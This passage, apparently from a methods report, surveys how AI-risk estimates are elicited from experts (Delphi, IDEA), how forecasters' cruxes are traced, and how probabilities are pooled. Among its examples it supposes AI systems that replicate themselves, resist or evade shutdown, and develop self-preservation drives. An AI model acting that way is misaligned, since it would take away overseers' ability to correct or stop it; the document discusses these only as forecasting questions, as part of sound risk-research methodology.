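Each of these figures is conditional on its scenario, so neither column is a forecast. The scenario descriptions were short, and Saeri and colleagues accept that different people may have imagined quite different policies. The drop from 21.5% to 12% therefore doesn't estimate the effect of any particular law.

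The panel never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe from the 18 risks. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the total would be $1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$. But they aren't independent, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps a terrorist make a virus could count as a dangerous capability, a weapon, and a failure of governance. If every catastrophe on the list also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, the total would be 21.5%, and the panel's answers are compatible with almost any figure above that.

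The figure of 18 depends on applying a sharp cutoff to uncertain estimates. Estimates for false information, for instance, averaged 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. The averages are also means, so a few very worried people can raise them substantially. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the mean is 10.8%. Participants disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, most of all for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI.

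They agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. They rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Consensus on these five-point ratings required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and a minimum share to be exactly on it (60% in the paper's methods section, 50% in its supplement). They reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

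Each participant could choose up to three top concerns from the full list of risks. These choices are closer to judgments of priority than the probabilities are, but there was no consensus. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of participants chose them. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was only 20th by expected severity.

### What the rounds changed

In the second and third rounds, participants saw histograms of the group's answers, the anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments, some written by a language model. The form already contained their previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. The main results give the panel's final answers without comparing them with the first round, so they don't show whether three rounds produced different results from one. The team has published its data, so others can check, but they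 would need to separate people who changed their minds from people who left, since 58 participants didn't finish.

The comments show that participants did read what others had written. One complained that colleagues underestimated how often users provoke toxic content on purpose. Another, rating the danger that AI works less well for some groups of people, quoted two earlier comments and asked whether harm meant the total harm or the difference from a world without AI. An AI system that misjudges kidney disease in some patients might kill dozens a year, yet still do better than the test those patients would otherwise get. Participants who held the same opinion could therefore give different ratings, depending on which meaning they used. The organiser could have settled the question quickly in a meeting, but in a Delphi it became another anonymous comment for participants to read.

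### Why tournaments give much lower numbers

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of global catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01–0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 from that tournament and a related study. The panel's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range.

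Most of the gap may come from how the two studies defined a catastrophe. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. The MIT-led panel set the threshold at one million deaths, and also counted events with no deaths if the financial or political damage was large enough. The twentieth century had many wars, famines and epidemics that killed over a million people, but none that killed a tenth of humanity. The same person could therefore answer 20% in the Delphi and 0.1% in the tournament without contradiction.

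Other differences tend to raise the panel's estimates relative to the tournament's. Panel members rated the subjects they had chosen to work on, and they imagined a world without new safeguards. The answer format may also have mattered. A panel member with no idea how bad things will get might spread the 100 points evenly, which puts 20% on catastrophe. The tournament's forecasters typed in a single number and could easily enter a tiny one.

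The questions may not explain the whole difference, though. In earlier tournaments, specialists often gave higher probabilities of extreme events than superforecasters did, even when both groups answered the same question. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be less well calibrated. They add that the panel's figures are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting websites, but they cite a question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which uses yet another definition. To separate the effects, an organiser would have to give one group both definitions and both answer formats.

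### How IDEA adds a discussion

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi with a conversation in the middle. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions about biosecurity, such as how to keep out foreign pests. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the procedure:

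1. The organiser recruits 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds and explains the questions at an opening meeting.
2. Each expert investigates alone and sends a private estimate. Experts may consult anyone except one another.
3. An analyst returns a graph of all the estimates, labelled with code names.
4. The group discusses the results by email, on a web forum, by phone or in a workshop. A facilitator picks contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value very high or very low.
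5. Each expert sends a second private estimate.
6. The analyst combines these, usually by averaging them.

Experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments, not to reach a consensus. If an expert's estimate is still an outlier afterwards, it is included in the final average. Hemming and colleagues advise removing an outlier only if it is plainly impossible. They also advise against choosing experts by fame, because age, publications and colleagues' recommendations are poor guides to who will judge well. Past performance on similar questions is a better guide, and some organisers use it to give certain experts more weight.

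In their guide, Hemming and colleagues hold back background material, such as the latest data, until experts have given their first estimates. They do this because people tend to anchor on whatever number they see, and so that the experts have to find and weigh their own evidence first.

### Four numbers for one quantity

When IDEA asks for a quantity, each expert answers four questions, in this order:

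1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest numbers?

Experts give the extremes first because a person who starts with a best guess tends to stay close to it. The word "realistically" discourages useless limits such as 0% and 100%. A confidence below 50% would mean that the expert thinks the truth is probably outside the range, which is hardly ever what people who give such a figure believe.

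Because experts choose their own confidence, their ranges aren't directly comparable. The analyst rescales them to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If $L$, $U$ and $B$ are the lowest value, the highest value and the best guess, $C$ is the expert's confidence and $S$ is the target, the new limits are

$$L' = B - (B-L)\times\frac{S}{C} \quad\text{and}\quad U' = B + (U-B)\times\frac{S}{C}$$

Suppose a researcher estimates what percentage of true statements a lie detector for language models will flag as lies when applied to a larger model. She gives 4% as the lowest value, 30% as the highest and 10% as her best guess, and is 60% confident that the range contains the true value. To widen the range to 80% confidence, the analyst multiplies each distance from the best guess by $80/60$. The lower distance grows from 6 points to 8 and the upper one from 20 to about 27, so the new range is about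 2% to 37%. The best guess stays at 10%. If the rule produces an impossible value, such as a negative percentage, the analyst cuts the range off at the nearest possible value.

In an experiment by Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues that the guide cites, people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level than when the organiser set one. This supports asking for a level even though it will be replaced, a step that looks pointless and that participants often complain about. The rescaling is crude. For a bell-shaped distribution, going from 60% to 80% confidence would multiply the distances by about 1.52 rather than 1.33, which would give the researcher a range of about 1% to 40%. Hemming and colleagues prefer the simple rule because its purpose is to let experts compare their ranges before the discussion, and because anyone who dislikes the result can change it in the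 second round.

For a single event, such as whether a government will stop a training run before 2030, the expert gives only the lowest plausible probability, the highest and a best guess. IDEA omits the fourth question, on confidence level, because the answer would be a probability about a probability, which few people can state sensibly.

### Testing IDEA

The protocol's first full trial was a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency launched in 2011. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that IDEA forecast geopolitical events well compared with an equally weighted average of forecasts and a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Some of the differences weren't statistically significant, and Hanea and colleagues suggest the study may have been too small to detect important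 effects. They offer the results partly as conjectures for later work.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested numerical estimates about the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 people with varying knowledge of the reef to eight groups. Participants estimated 14 quantities that nobody could know yet, and the researchers later checked the estimates against the true values. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and the second round improved both.

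Some of this is arithmetic, because the squared error of an average can never be larger than the average squared error of its members. A group average will therefore be more accurate than its typical member even without discussion. The improvement in the second round is better evidence for IDEA, but by then participants had seen each other's numbers, talked, and had time to think again, and any of these could have helped.

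An example in the practical guide shows how much discussion can improve an estimate and how easy it is to give the discussion too much credit. A group estimated the density of coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. All but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but the exception was so high that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The discussion had evidently caught a bad error, but the median of the first round would already have been 0.50 or less, so an analyst who used medians would have got most of the benefit without a discussion.

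The repliCATS project, based in Melbourne, used the IDEA protocol for a task closer to a researcher's everyday work. Participants read a claim from a published paper in the social or behavioural sciences, estimated the probability that a repeat of the study would find the same result, discussed it, and estimated again. In a validation test by Hannah Fraser and colleagues (2023), the groups correctly classified 21 of 25 claims with known outcomes (84%).

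Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues (2024) found lower accuracy in a harder test. They had groups judge claims from early papers about the COVID-19 pandemic, then compared the judgments with 29 new replications. Experienced participants classified 61% correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few claims, luck may also explain part of the gap between this test and the earlier one. The pandemic papers also came from a new field, where participants had less information to base their judgments on. Alignment research is more like that field than like established psychology, so 84% probably overstates how well a panel could identify solid alignment papers.

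### SaferAI's two studies of hacking

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk, has applied IDEA to cyberattacks because it wanted to translate scores on AI benchmarks into estimates of harm. A benchmark may show that an AI model can solve a certain hacking puzzle, but nobody has enough data to calculate how many more companies criminals will break into as a result.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, began with a two-hour online pilot. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating and deploying malware without AI. The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty and, for each one, estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could reliably solve that puzzle but none harder. They had seven and a half minutes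 to read and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

SaferAI invited 20 experts, of whom eleven accepted and only seven answered every question. They put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. o1 and its contemporaries are long out of date, so the second range is now more relevant. Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two experts because conversations after the workshop showed that they had misread the question. Discussion in IDEA is meant to catch such mistakes, but five minutes was evidently too short.

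The main study was slower and much more demanding. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different attacks and asked human experts about one of them, in which a skilled criminal gang holds a small or medium-sized company's data to ransom. The model had ten factors, including the number of gangs, how often each attacks, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage. Each expert estimated every factor at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates in a round. Each estimate required four numbers and a written reason, which came to 200 numbers per expert in one round and 400 in two.

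SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked alone, met in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and then revised their answers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. SaferAI therefore used language models in place of experts for the other eight attacks.

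The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, than about probabilities, and the spread in the quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because probabilities are capped at 100%, which limits how far apart the estimates can be, while the number of gangs has no such cap. Some answers also suggested fatigue or confusion. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, which would mean that AI hinders the criminals. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability.

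SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. Murray and colleagues suggest that experts with low correlations may be over- or underconfident. That would follow if everyone had the same information, but an expert who has investigated real ransomware attacks may be right to disagree with the group and still give a narrow range.

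A bigger concern is that SaferAI showed experts the figures without AI, along with past incidents, before their first estimates, which the IDEA guide warns against. It could hardly avoid this, because the experts had to estimate how much AI would change those figures. But someone who has just read "25%" may well answer 30% partly because it is close to 25%. Giving a second group a starting figure of 15% and comparing the two groups' estimates of the increase would show how much the anchor matters.

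Experts don't accept every number they see, though. In a test that Murray and colleagues describe, the team sent a cybersecurity reviewer 12 probabilities for attacks without AI, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. But this was one person checking figures from a familiar field, and false estimates about future AI systems would be harder to spot.

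SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. The participants were cybersecurity experts, so the results also provide little evidence about alignment researchers' judgment. But Murray and colleagues think the method could transfer to questions about misaligned AI, which would require breaking a misalignment scenario into steps that experts can estimate.

### Choosing between the two

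A Delphi suits a large panel better than IDEA does, because adding a hundred participants to an existing survey takes little extra work, whereas a discussion among a hundred people would be useless. A Delphi can still demand a lot of each participant. In the MIT-led study, a complete answer on one risk took 28 ratings and two sets of probabilities, and the average participant claimed expertise in more than eight risks. IDEA needs fewer participants but more staff, because someone has to run the discussion and prepare the graphs. For up to 30 questions, Hemming and colleagues allow between two weeks and four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation.

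Delphi also protects better than IDEA against the influence of confident speakers. IDEA's second estimate is private, so nobody has to back down in public, but a persuasive person can still change minds in the discussion without having better evidence. Holding the discussion by email or on a web forum under code names would reduce this problem, but the conversation would be slower and less detailed.

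In a field as small as alignment, neither method can guarantee anonymity. Many researchers have repeated their own arguments in public for years, and colleagues may recognise them from two sentences. Some panel members may also have taken their first estimate from the same well-known person, so their estimates would not be independent even in the first round. An organiser can ask participants whose views have influenced theirs most, and check whether those who name the same person give similar estimates.

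Both methods can lose the reasons behind estimates, but at different points. In a Delphi that returns only medians and ranges, outliers learn that others disagree but not why, which encourages them to conform. The MIT-led study avoided this by circulating the comments, but a participant who objected to one couldn't get an answer until the next month, if at all. IDEA allows an immediate reply, but the final average doesn't show what was discussed. Two experts can both estimate 20%, one because they fear deceptive AI and the other because they fear careless governments. The organiser therefore needs to record the discussion and ask for a written reason with both the first and second estimates.

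IDEA is usually the better choice for a dozen alignment researchers with a technical disagreement, because misunderstandings are likely and the group is small enough to talk them through. Delphi suits a survey of several hundred people whose questions have already passed a trial run. An organiser with enough time could do both, using a small IDEA group to find ambiguities in the questions and then sending the corrected versions to a large Delphi panel.

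## Tracing why experts still disagree after discussion

After three rounds of Delphi, the MIT-led panel still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters argued for months and barely persuaded each other. When disagreement like this persists, an organiser can look for a crux, a question whose answer would change both sides' views. For example, if two researchers disagree about the risk only because one expects AI systems to resist being shut down and the other doesn't, they will agree once they find out whether the systems resist.

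### Putting numbers on a crux

Each person gives four probabilities: $p$ for the catastrophe, $q$ for the crux event, $p_1$ for the catastrophe if the crux event happens, and $p_0$ if it doesn't. The four have to fit together:

$$p = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

Someone who says 10% for the catastrophe, 50% for the crux event and 30% for the catastrophe if it happens has made a mistake, because the last two numbers already imply a risk of at least 15%. The expected change in a person's belief is

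$$q\,|p_1-p| + (1-q)\,|p_0-p|$$

An alarming event can score zero if it doesn't change a participant's estimate of extinction risk. One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data gave a 15% chance of very damaging AI-assisted cyberattacks before 2030, but put the risk of extinction at 3% whether or not they happened.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the answers of two participants under the aliases Riley and Flint. The crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

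| | Riley | Flint |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 30% | 1.1% |
| Crux event happens | 55% | 1% |
| Catastrophe if it happens | 35% | 1.3% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 23.9% | 1.1% |

Riley expects to move by $0.55 \times 5 + 0.45 \times 6.1 \approx 5.5$ percentage points. Flint expects to move by about 0.004 points.

The gap between them is 28.9 points. It would grow to 33.7 if METR found these abilities and shrink to 22.8 if it didn't. To get a single expected gap, one needs a single probability for the crux event, but Riley said 55% and Flint 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which here gives 10%:

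$$0.10 \times 33.7 + 0.90 \times 22.8 \approx 23.9$$

The answer should therefore narrow the gap by about 5 points, or 17%, but this figure depends heavily on the compromise probability. With Riley's 55%, the expected gap is 28.8 points, almost the same as now, and with Flint's 1% it is 22.9. Consistent people can't expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, since they would already have changed it, so each can only expect the other to come closer. Flint expects METR to find nothing and Riley to become less worried, while Riley expects Flint's estimate to stay about the same.

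Percentage points also make changes near zero look trivial, although going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles a risk. The institute therefore prefers a logarithmic measure, which gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove:

$$1 - \frac{q\,H(p_1) + (1-q)\,H(p_0)}{H(p)}, \quad H(x) = -x\log x - (1-x)\log(1-x)$$

An irrelevant question scores 0%, and one that settles the matter scores 100%. The METR question scores about 1.2% for Riley, even though Riley expects to move by 5.5 points.

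To illustrate a nearly perfect crux, Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They disagree about extinction only because they disagree about growth, so by 2030, when they would know whether the growth had happened, they would agree on the risk.

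### Eight weeks of argument

Riley and Flint took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and work out what evidence would change their minds. The institute ran it in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, so the forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, so even this group was broader than alignment researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

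The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs every two weeks to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. From these, the institute wrote 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
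|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| At least one of these within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
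| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited policymakers' response to AI that spring, so even this small convergence wasn't all due to the discussion.

The METR question was the strongest near-term crux, but for the median pair it would close only about one point of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. Riley and Flint were an unusually good case. The questions' scores can't be added up to show how much they explain together, because the events are related and the institute didn't ask how people would react to several at once. The scores are low partly because of arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%.

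The conditional estimates were shaky. One question was about two separate incidents in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long version. The hour-long figure was lower than the group's starting estimate, and individual answers in that version ranged from 6% to 90%.

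A change of mind among alignment researchers would have moved the concerned group most by 2030. If at least three of five named people, including Christiano, Nanda and Ngo, said that their estimates had halved, the group's median would fall to 6%. The median sceptic wouldn't move at all. Sceptics would have learned most from a change of mind among superforecasters. Both responses can be reasonable, because people whose reasoning you trust have probably seen good evidence if they change their minds. But this means that the question that would move one side most is of little use for persuading the other.

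The sceptics and the concerned group seemed closer in their views over longer periods, but they agreed less about the next thousand years than it appears, because the bad outcomes they considered ranged from extinction to a severe fall in human well-being. They also differed on timing, as the sceptics spread their probability over centuries while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything that matters, whether it would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

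A concerned participant, alias Teshi, noticed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. In the earlier example of decomposition, that choice alone changed the estimated risk from low to high.

### Interviews that produce cruxes

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used structured interviews to find better questions. They asked three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk how likely AI was to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. Then they asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate. Interviewees could make one event depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed a tree. One warning sign for 2030 was an AI system freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's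 population for over a year.

The team turned the interview answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each would change their minds. Thirteen of these questions were compared with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, and nine were more informative than all ten. The interview questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This was a weak comparison, since nobody had chosen the popular questions to be informative about extinction. Even the best interview question would have removed only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average.

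The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms, while the experts also valued questions about advanced capabilities and whether alignment had succeeded. The samples are small, but the difference matches the one in the adversarial collaboration. The method takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

### Tools, agents and unfamiliar ideas

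Field's survey of AI experts examined whether they disagree because they have different ideas of what AI is. Respondents who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to believe that people can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Each view is a cluster of statements linked by correlations of 0.25 or more. These correlations don't prove that the experts form two separate camps, because they could also appear if most experts were somewhere in between.

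Many respondents didn't know the field's basic ideas. A third knew the alignment problem only by name or not at all, and 58% knew as little about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Even so, there is only weak evidence that unfamiliarity causes the scepticism. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. The few safety researchers in the sample, who were both well informed and worried, could have produced much of that correlation. Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, including a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and none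 of the readings changed their opinions much. But a five-minute text is unlikely to overturn a view of AI that someone has held for years.

The adversarial collaboration is a tougher test because the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject. They still barely changed their estimates. However, the institute had chosen people whose estimates had stayed low through the 2022 tournament, so the arguments had already failed to convince them. Estimates changed much more in the self-selected Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, where the median rose to 70% after one evening, though there was no control group. Unfamiliarity probably explains part of the disagreement among people who are new to the question, but little of it among people who have studied the arguments closely.

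### Unshared reasons or different starting points

Participants in the adversarial collaboration could summarise the other side's arguments well, which suggests that they hadn't simply misunderstood each other. But people can summarise an argument without having the tacit judgment behind it. A sceptic may not have watched the experiments that convinced a researcher that alignment is a hard technical problem, and the researcher may not have seen dramatic predictions fail often enough to share a superforecaster's sense that long chains of events rarely come true. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

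The other possibility is that the two sides start from different assumptions. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Nothing METR reports by 2030 would show which starting point is right.

Experts who interpret new evidence identically can also still disagree because they started from different probabilities. Suppose something happens that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by five, which raises Riley's probability of catastrophe from 30% to 68% and Flint's from 1.1% to 5.3%. Both have responded correctly, yet the gap between them has more than doubled in percentage points. To reach Riley's original 30%, Flint would need evidence nearly 40 times as likely if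 a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

Some of the gap may come from how people turn ignorance into a number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. One person might reasonably say 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, while another might say 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. Likewise, an expert who says 1% might be counting only the dangers that the evidence establishes, while one who says 30% might also be counting those it doesn't rule out.

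Different starting assumptions seem to explain the institute's results better than poor communication does, but the two explanations overlap, because an assumption can come from experience that nobody remembers in detail. An organiser could partly separate them by asking Flint to predict Riley's answers to new questions. If Flint predicts them accurately and still disagrees, Flint probably understands how Riley thinks. If the predictions are far off, Flint is missing some of Riley's reasoning.

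### What numbers leave out

A crux can combine two questions whose answers would change a risk estimate in opposite directions. If METR found that AI models could replicate and evade shutdown, one concerned participant would raise their risk estimate by ten points because dangerous AI would be closer. Another would be slightly less worried because the evaluations would have worked. Riley saw both effects and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out." An interviewer could ask separately about the models' abilities and the quality of the evaluations.

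The groups' members also disagreed about what explosive economic growth would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would consider a catastrophe more likely, eight would consider it less likely, and four wouldn't change their estimate. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

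Two people may also picture different events when they read the same question. A sceptic pointed out that METR could find all three abilities in a very weak form, while a worried researcher might imagine an AI system outwitting a government. They would give different conditional probabilities even if they would react identically to any particular event. An interviewer could expose the difference by asking each to describe what happened in the imagined 2030.

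People also predict their own future reactions poorly. The concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet a few lowered theirs considerably during the project because policymakers had started paying attention. An interviewer can therefore learn more by asking when someone's estimate last changed and going back over that occasion, as in the critical decision method, than by asking what would change it.

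*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises behind views of AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. If two experts disagree about definitions, an interviewer can ask a clearer question. If they disagree about facts, they may be able to agree on a forecast that both can check, but no forecast will settle a moral disagreement. Some participants in the adversarial collaboration didn't think it would necessarily be bad if AI replaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The institute had asked only for the year this would happen, so two people could have given the same date while one dreaded it and the other didn't.

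## Combining many estimates and weighting experts by calibration

When experts still disagree after weeks of argument, getting a single figure means combining their answers with a formula. Suppose five alignment researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%. Depending on the formula, the combined estimate is 25%, 14% or 10%, and one common adjustment can lower it to 6%.

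### Mean, median and odds

The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts $n$:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = \frac{1+5+10+30+80}{5}\% = 25.2\%$$

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each of several formulas for combining experts' estimates gives the correct probability. The mean is correct if the experts describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. If each of the five researchers has a one-in-five chance of having the right picture of AI, and only one of them can be right, the researcher who said 80% contributes 16 of the mean's 25.2 percentage points.

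The median is the middle answer, 10%. It doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from the middle, so a typing error or a wild guess hardly affects it. Using it makes sense if the extreme answers are probably mistakes, but it discards information if the researcher at 80% has seen something the others haven't.

The third formula works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The analyst multiplies the experts' odds, takes the $n$th root, and converts the result back to a probability:

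$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n} \approx 0.159, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o} \approx 13.7\%$$

This geometric mean of odds suits experts who have all seen the same evidence and differ only by random errors in how they read it. The analyst has to use odds because the geometric means of the raw probabilities are 10.4% for a catastrophe and 65.3% for no catastrophe, which don't add up to 100%.

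The formulas react very differently when one expert becomes more extreme.

| Formula | Original answers | 80% becomes 99% | 1% becomes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25.2% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.7% | 23.2% | 5.9% |

If one expert's answer drops from 1% to 0.01%, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by more than half. A single answer of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts said. This sensitivity is a serious weakness for questions about extinction, because the tiny probabilities people give depend so much on how the question is asked.

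### Extremising

Suppose two researchers start at 50% and each runs a separate experiment that would justify 80%. All three formulas give 80%, but somebody who had seen both experiments would be more confident than that. Each experiment multiplies the odds by four, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Extremising corrects for this by pushing the combined estimate away from 50%. If $\bar\ell$ is the average of the experts' log-odds (the logarithms of their odds), the usual formula is

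$$\ell = \gamma\,\bar\ell, \quad \gamma > 1$$

The formula gives the geometric mean of odds when $\gamma = 1$ and treats every expert's evidence as independent when $\gamma = n$. For the five researchers, the combined estimate falls from 13.7% with $\gamma = 1$ to 6.0% with $\gamma = 1.5$ and about 0.01% with $\gamma = 5$.

Extremising has improved scores in forecasting tournaments, where people know different things about the same question. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives a mathematical reason. When forecasters have different information, a small push towards the extremes is more likely to improve a combined forecast than to harm it. The argument is weaker for alignment researchers, because many have read the same papers and some defer to the same people. Overconfidence also weakens it. If two experts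 have independent evidence but each states log-odds twice as large as that evidence warrants, Tammet and colleagues' formula gives $\gamma = 1$, which means no extremising.

There is a more basic problem with pushing away from 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) uses the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters evidently have some reason to expect rain, so the analyst should push the 30% up, away from 20%, rather than down towards zero. If $\ell_0$ is the log-odds of the base rate, the formula becomes

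$$\ell = \ell_0 + \gamma\,(\bar\ell - \ell_0)$$

Unlike in weather forecasting, nobody knows the base rate for AI catastrophes. With $\gamma = 1.5$, extremising the five researchers' 13.7% gives 12% if the base rate is the highest of Freitas Groff's starting probabilities (1 in 6), and 86% if it is the lowest (1 in 10,000). For elections or exchange rates, an analyst can estimate both $\gamma$ and the base rate from hundreds of resolved questions. No such record exists for long-run AI risk, so extremising mostly adds the analyst's own opinion to the experts'.

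### More experts, and two camps

If a sixth researcher joins and says 10%, the mean falls from 25.2% to 22.7%, the geometric mean of odds falls from 13.7% to 13.0%, and the median doesn't change. With the original five answers, switching from the mean to the median changes the result by 15 points. A larger panel makes the result depend less on who happened to answer, but it doesn't make the formulas agree. Even with AI Impacts' 1,321 answers about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was more than three times the median. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, conclude from simulations and experiments that five to twelve experts are enough for a fairly robust equally weighted average, and that more add very little. An organiser with a dozen good answers should therefore spend the remaining time on the formula and the wording.

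The choice of averaging method is easy to overlook because it often doesn't affect a yes-or-no verdict. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all imply that a catastrophe is less likely than not, so a test that counts only correct yes-or-no answers would rate them equally. But if a government would act on a 20% risk and not on a 10% one, its decision would depend on which method it used.

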